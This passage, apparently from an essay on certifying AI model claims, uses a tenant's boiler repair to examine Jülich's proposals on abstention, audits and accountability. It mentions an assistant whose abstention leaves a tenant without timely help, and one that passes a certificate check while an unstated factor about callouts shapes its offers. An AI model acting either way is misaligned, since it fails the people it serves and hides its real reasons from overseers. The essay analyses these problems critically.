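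Much in the example also depends on choices made outside the calculation. The association might decide that a tenant's word about her own thermometer isn't a proper record, and her case would stay in the first row. The association still has to send an engineer on some day, and if "Undetermined" means that she keeps the visit in six days, the assistant's abstention harms her as much as its bad reason did. Jülich recognises that companies could exploit abstention. A vendor could narrow the cases that the system covers, or allow it so little computing time that it rarely reaches a verdict. He warns that abstaining can become "responsibility-laundering", and wants outsiders to be able to audit these settings and any changes to them.

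Another difficulty is technical, because the bounds from strict calculations quickly become too wide to support a conclusion about large language models. Jülich therefore accepts substitutes, such as statistical guarantees or retrieved documents, and treats the certificate as a check that a claim must pass before it reaches the user. Such a certificate supports the claim but doesn't explain how the model came to make it. An assistant could therefore pass the check with a sound claim about the bedroom even though the line about callouts influenced which visits it offered.

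Somebody also has to answer for the certificate. If the forecast was wrong, the tenant can take that up with the weather service. If the method that turned forecasts into room temperatures was faulty, whoever built it, perhaps the developer, has to answer for it. An auditor who approved the method has to answer for the approval. The threshold is different, because no calculation can show that sixteen degrees is the right minimum for a newborn, or that a landlord should put a midwife's advice ahead of its own budget. Jülich calls such standards institutional and ethical choices, and in the boiler case they are the association's choices.

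British landlords already have a similar arrangement, in which a registered engineer checks the gas appliances in a rented home each year and signs a record of the result. The engineer is responsible for the check, but the landlord still has to keep the boiler safe and can't send a worried tenant to the engineer to ask why that matters. A certificate for the assistant's claims would leave the association in much the same position. The association would have had to choose the threshold, the acceptable evidence and the meaning of "Undetermined" before any tenant wrote in, so a tenant who asked why sixteen degrees was enough would be asking about a reason the association had written itself.
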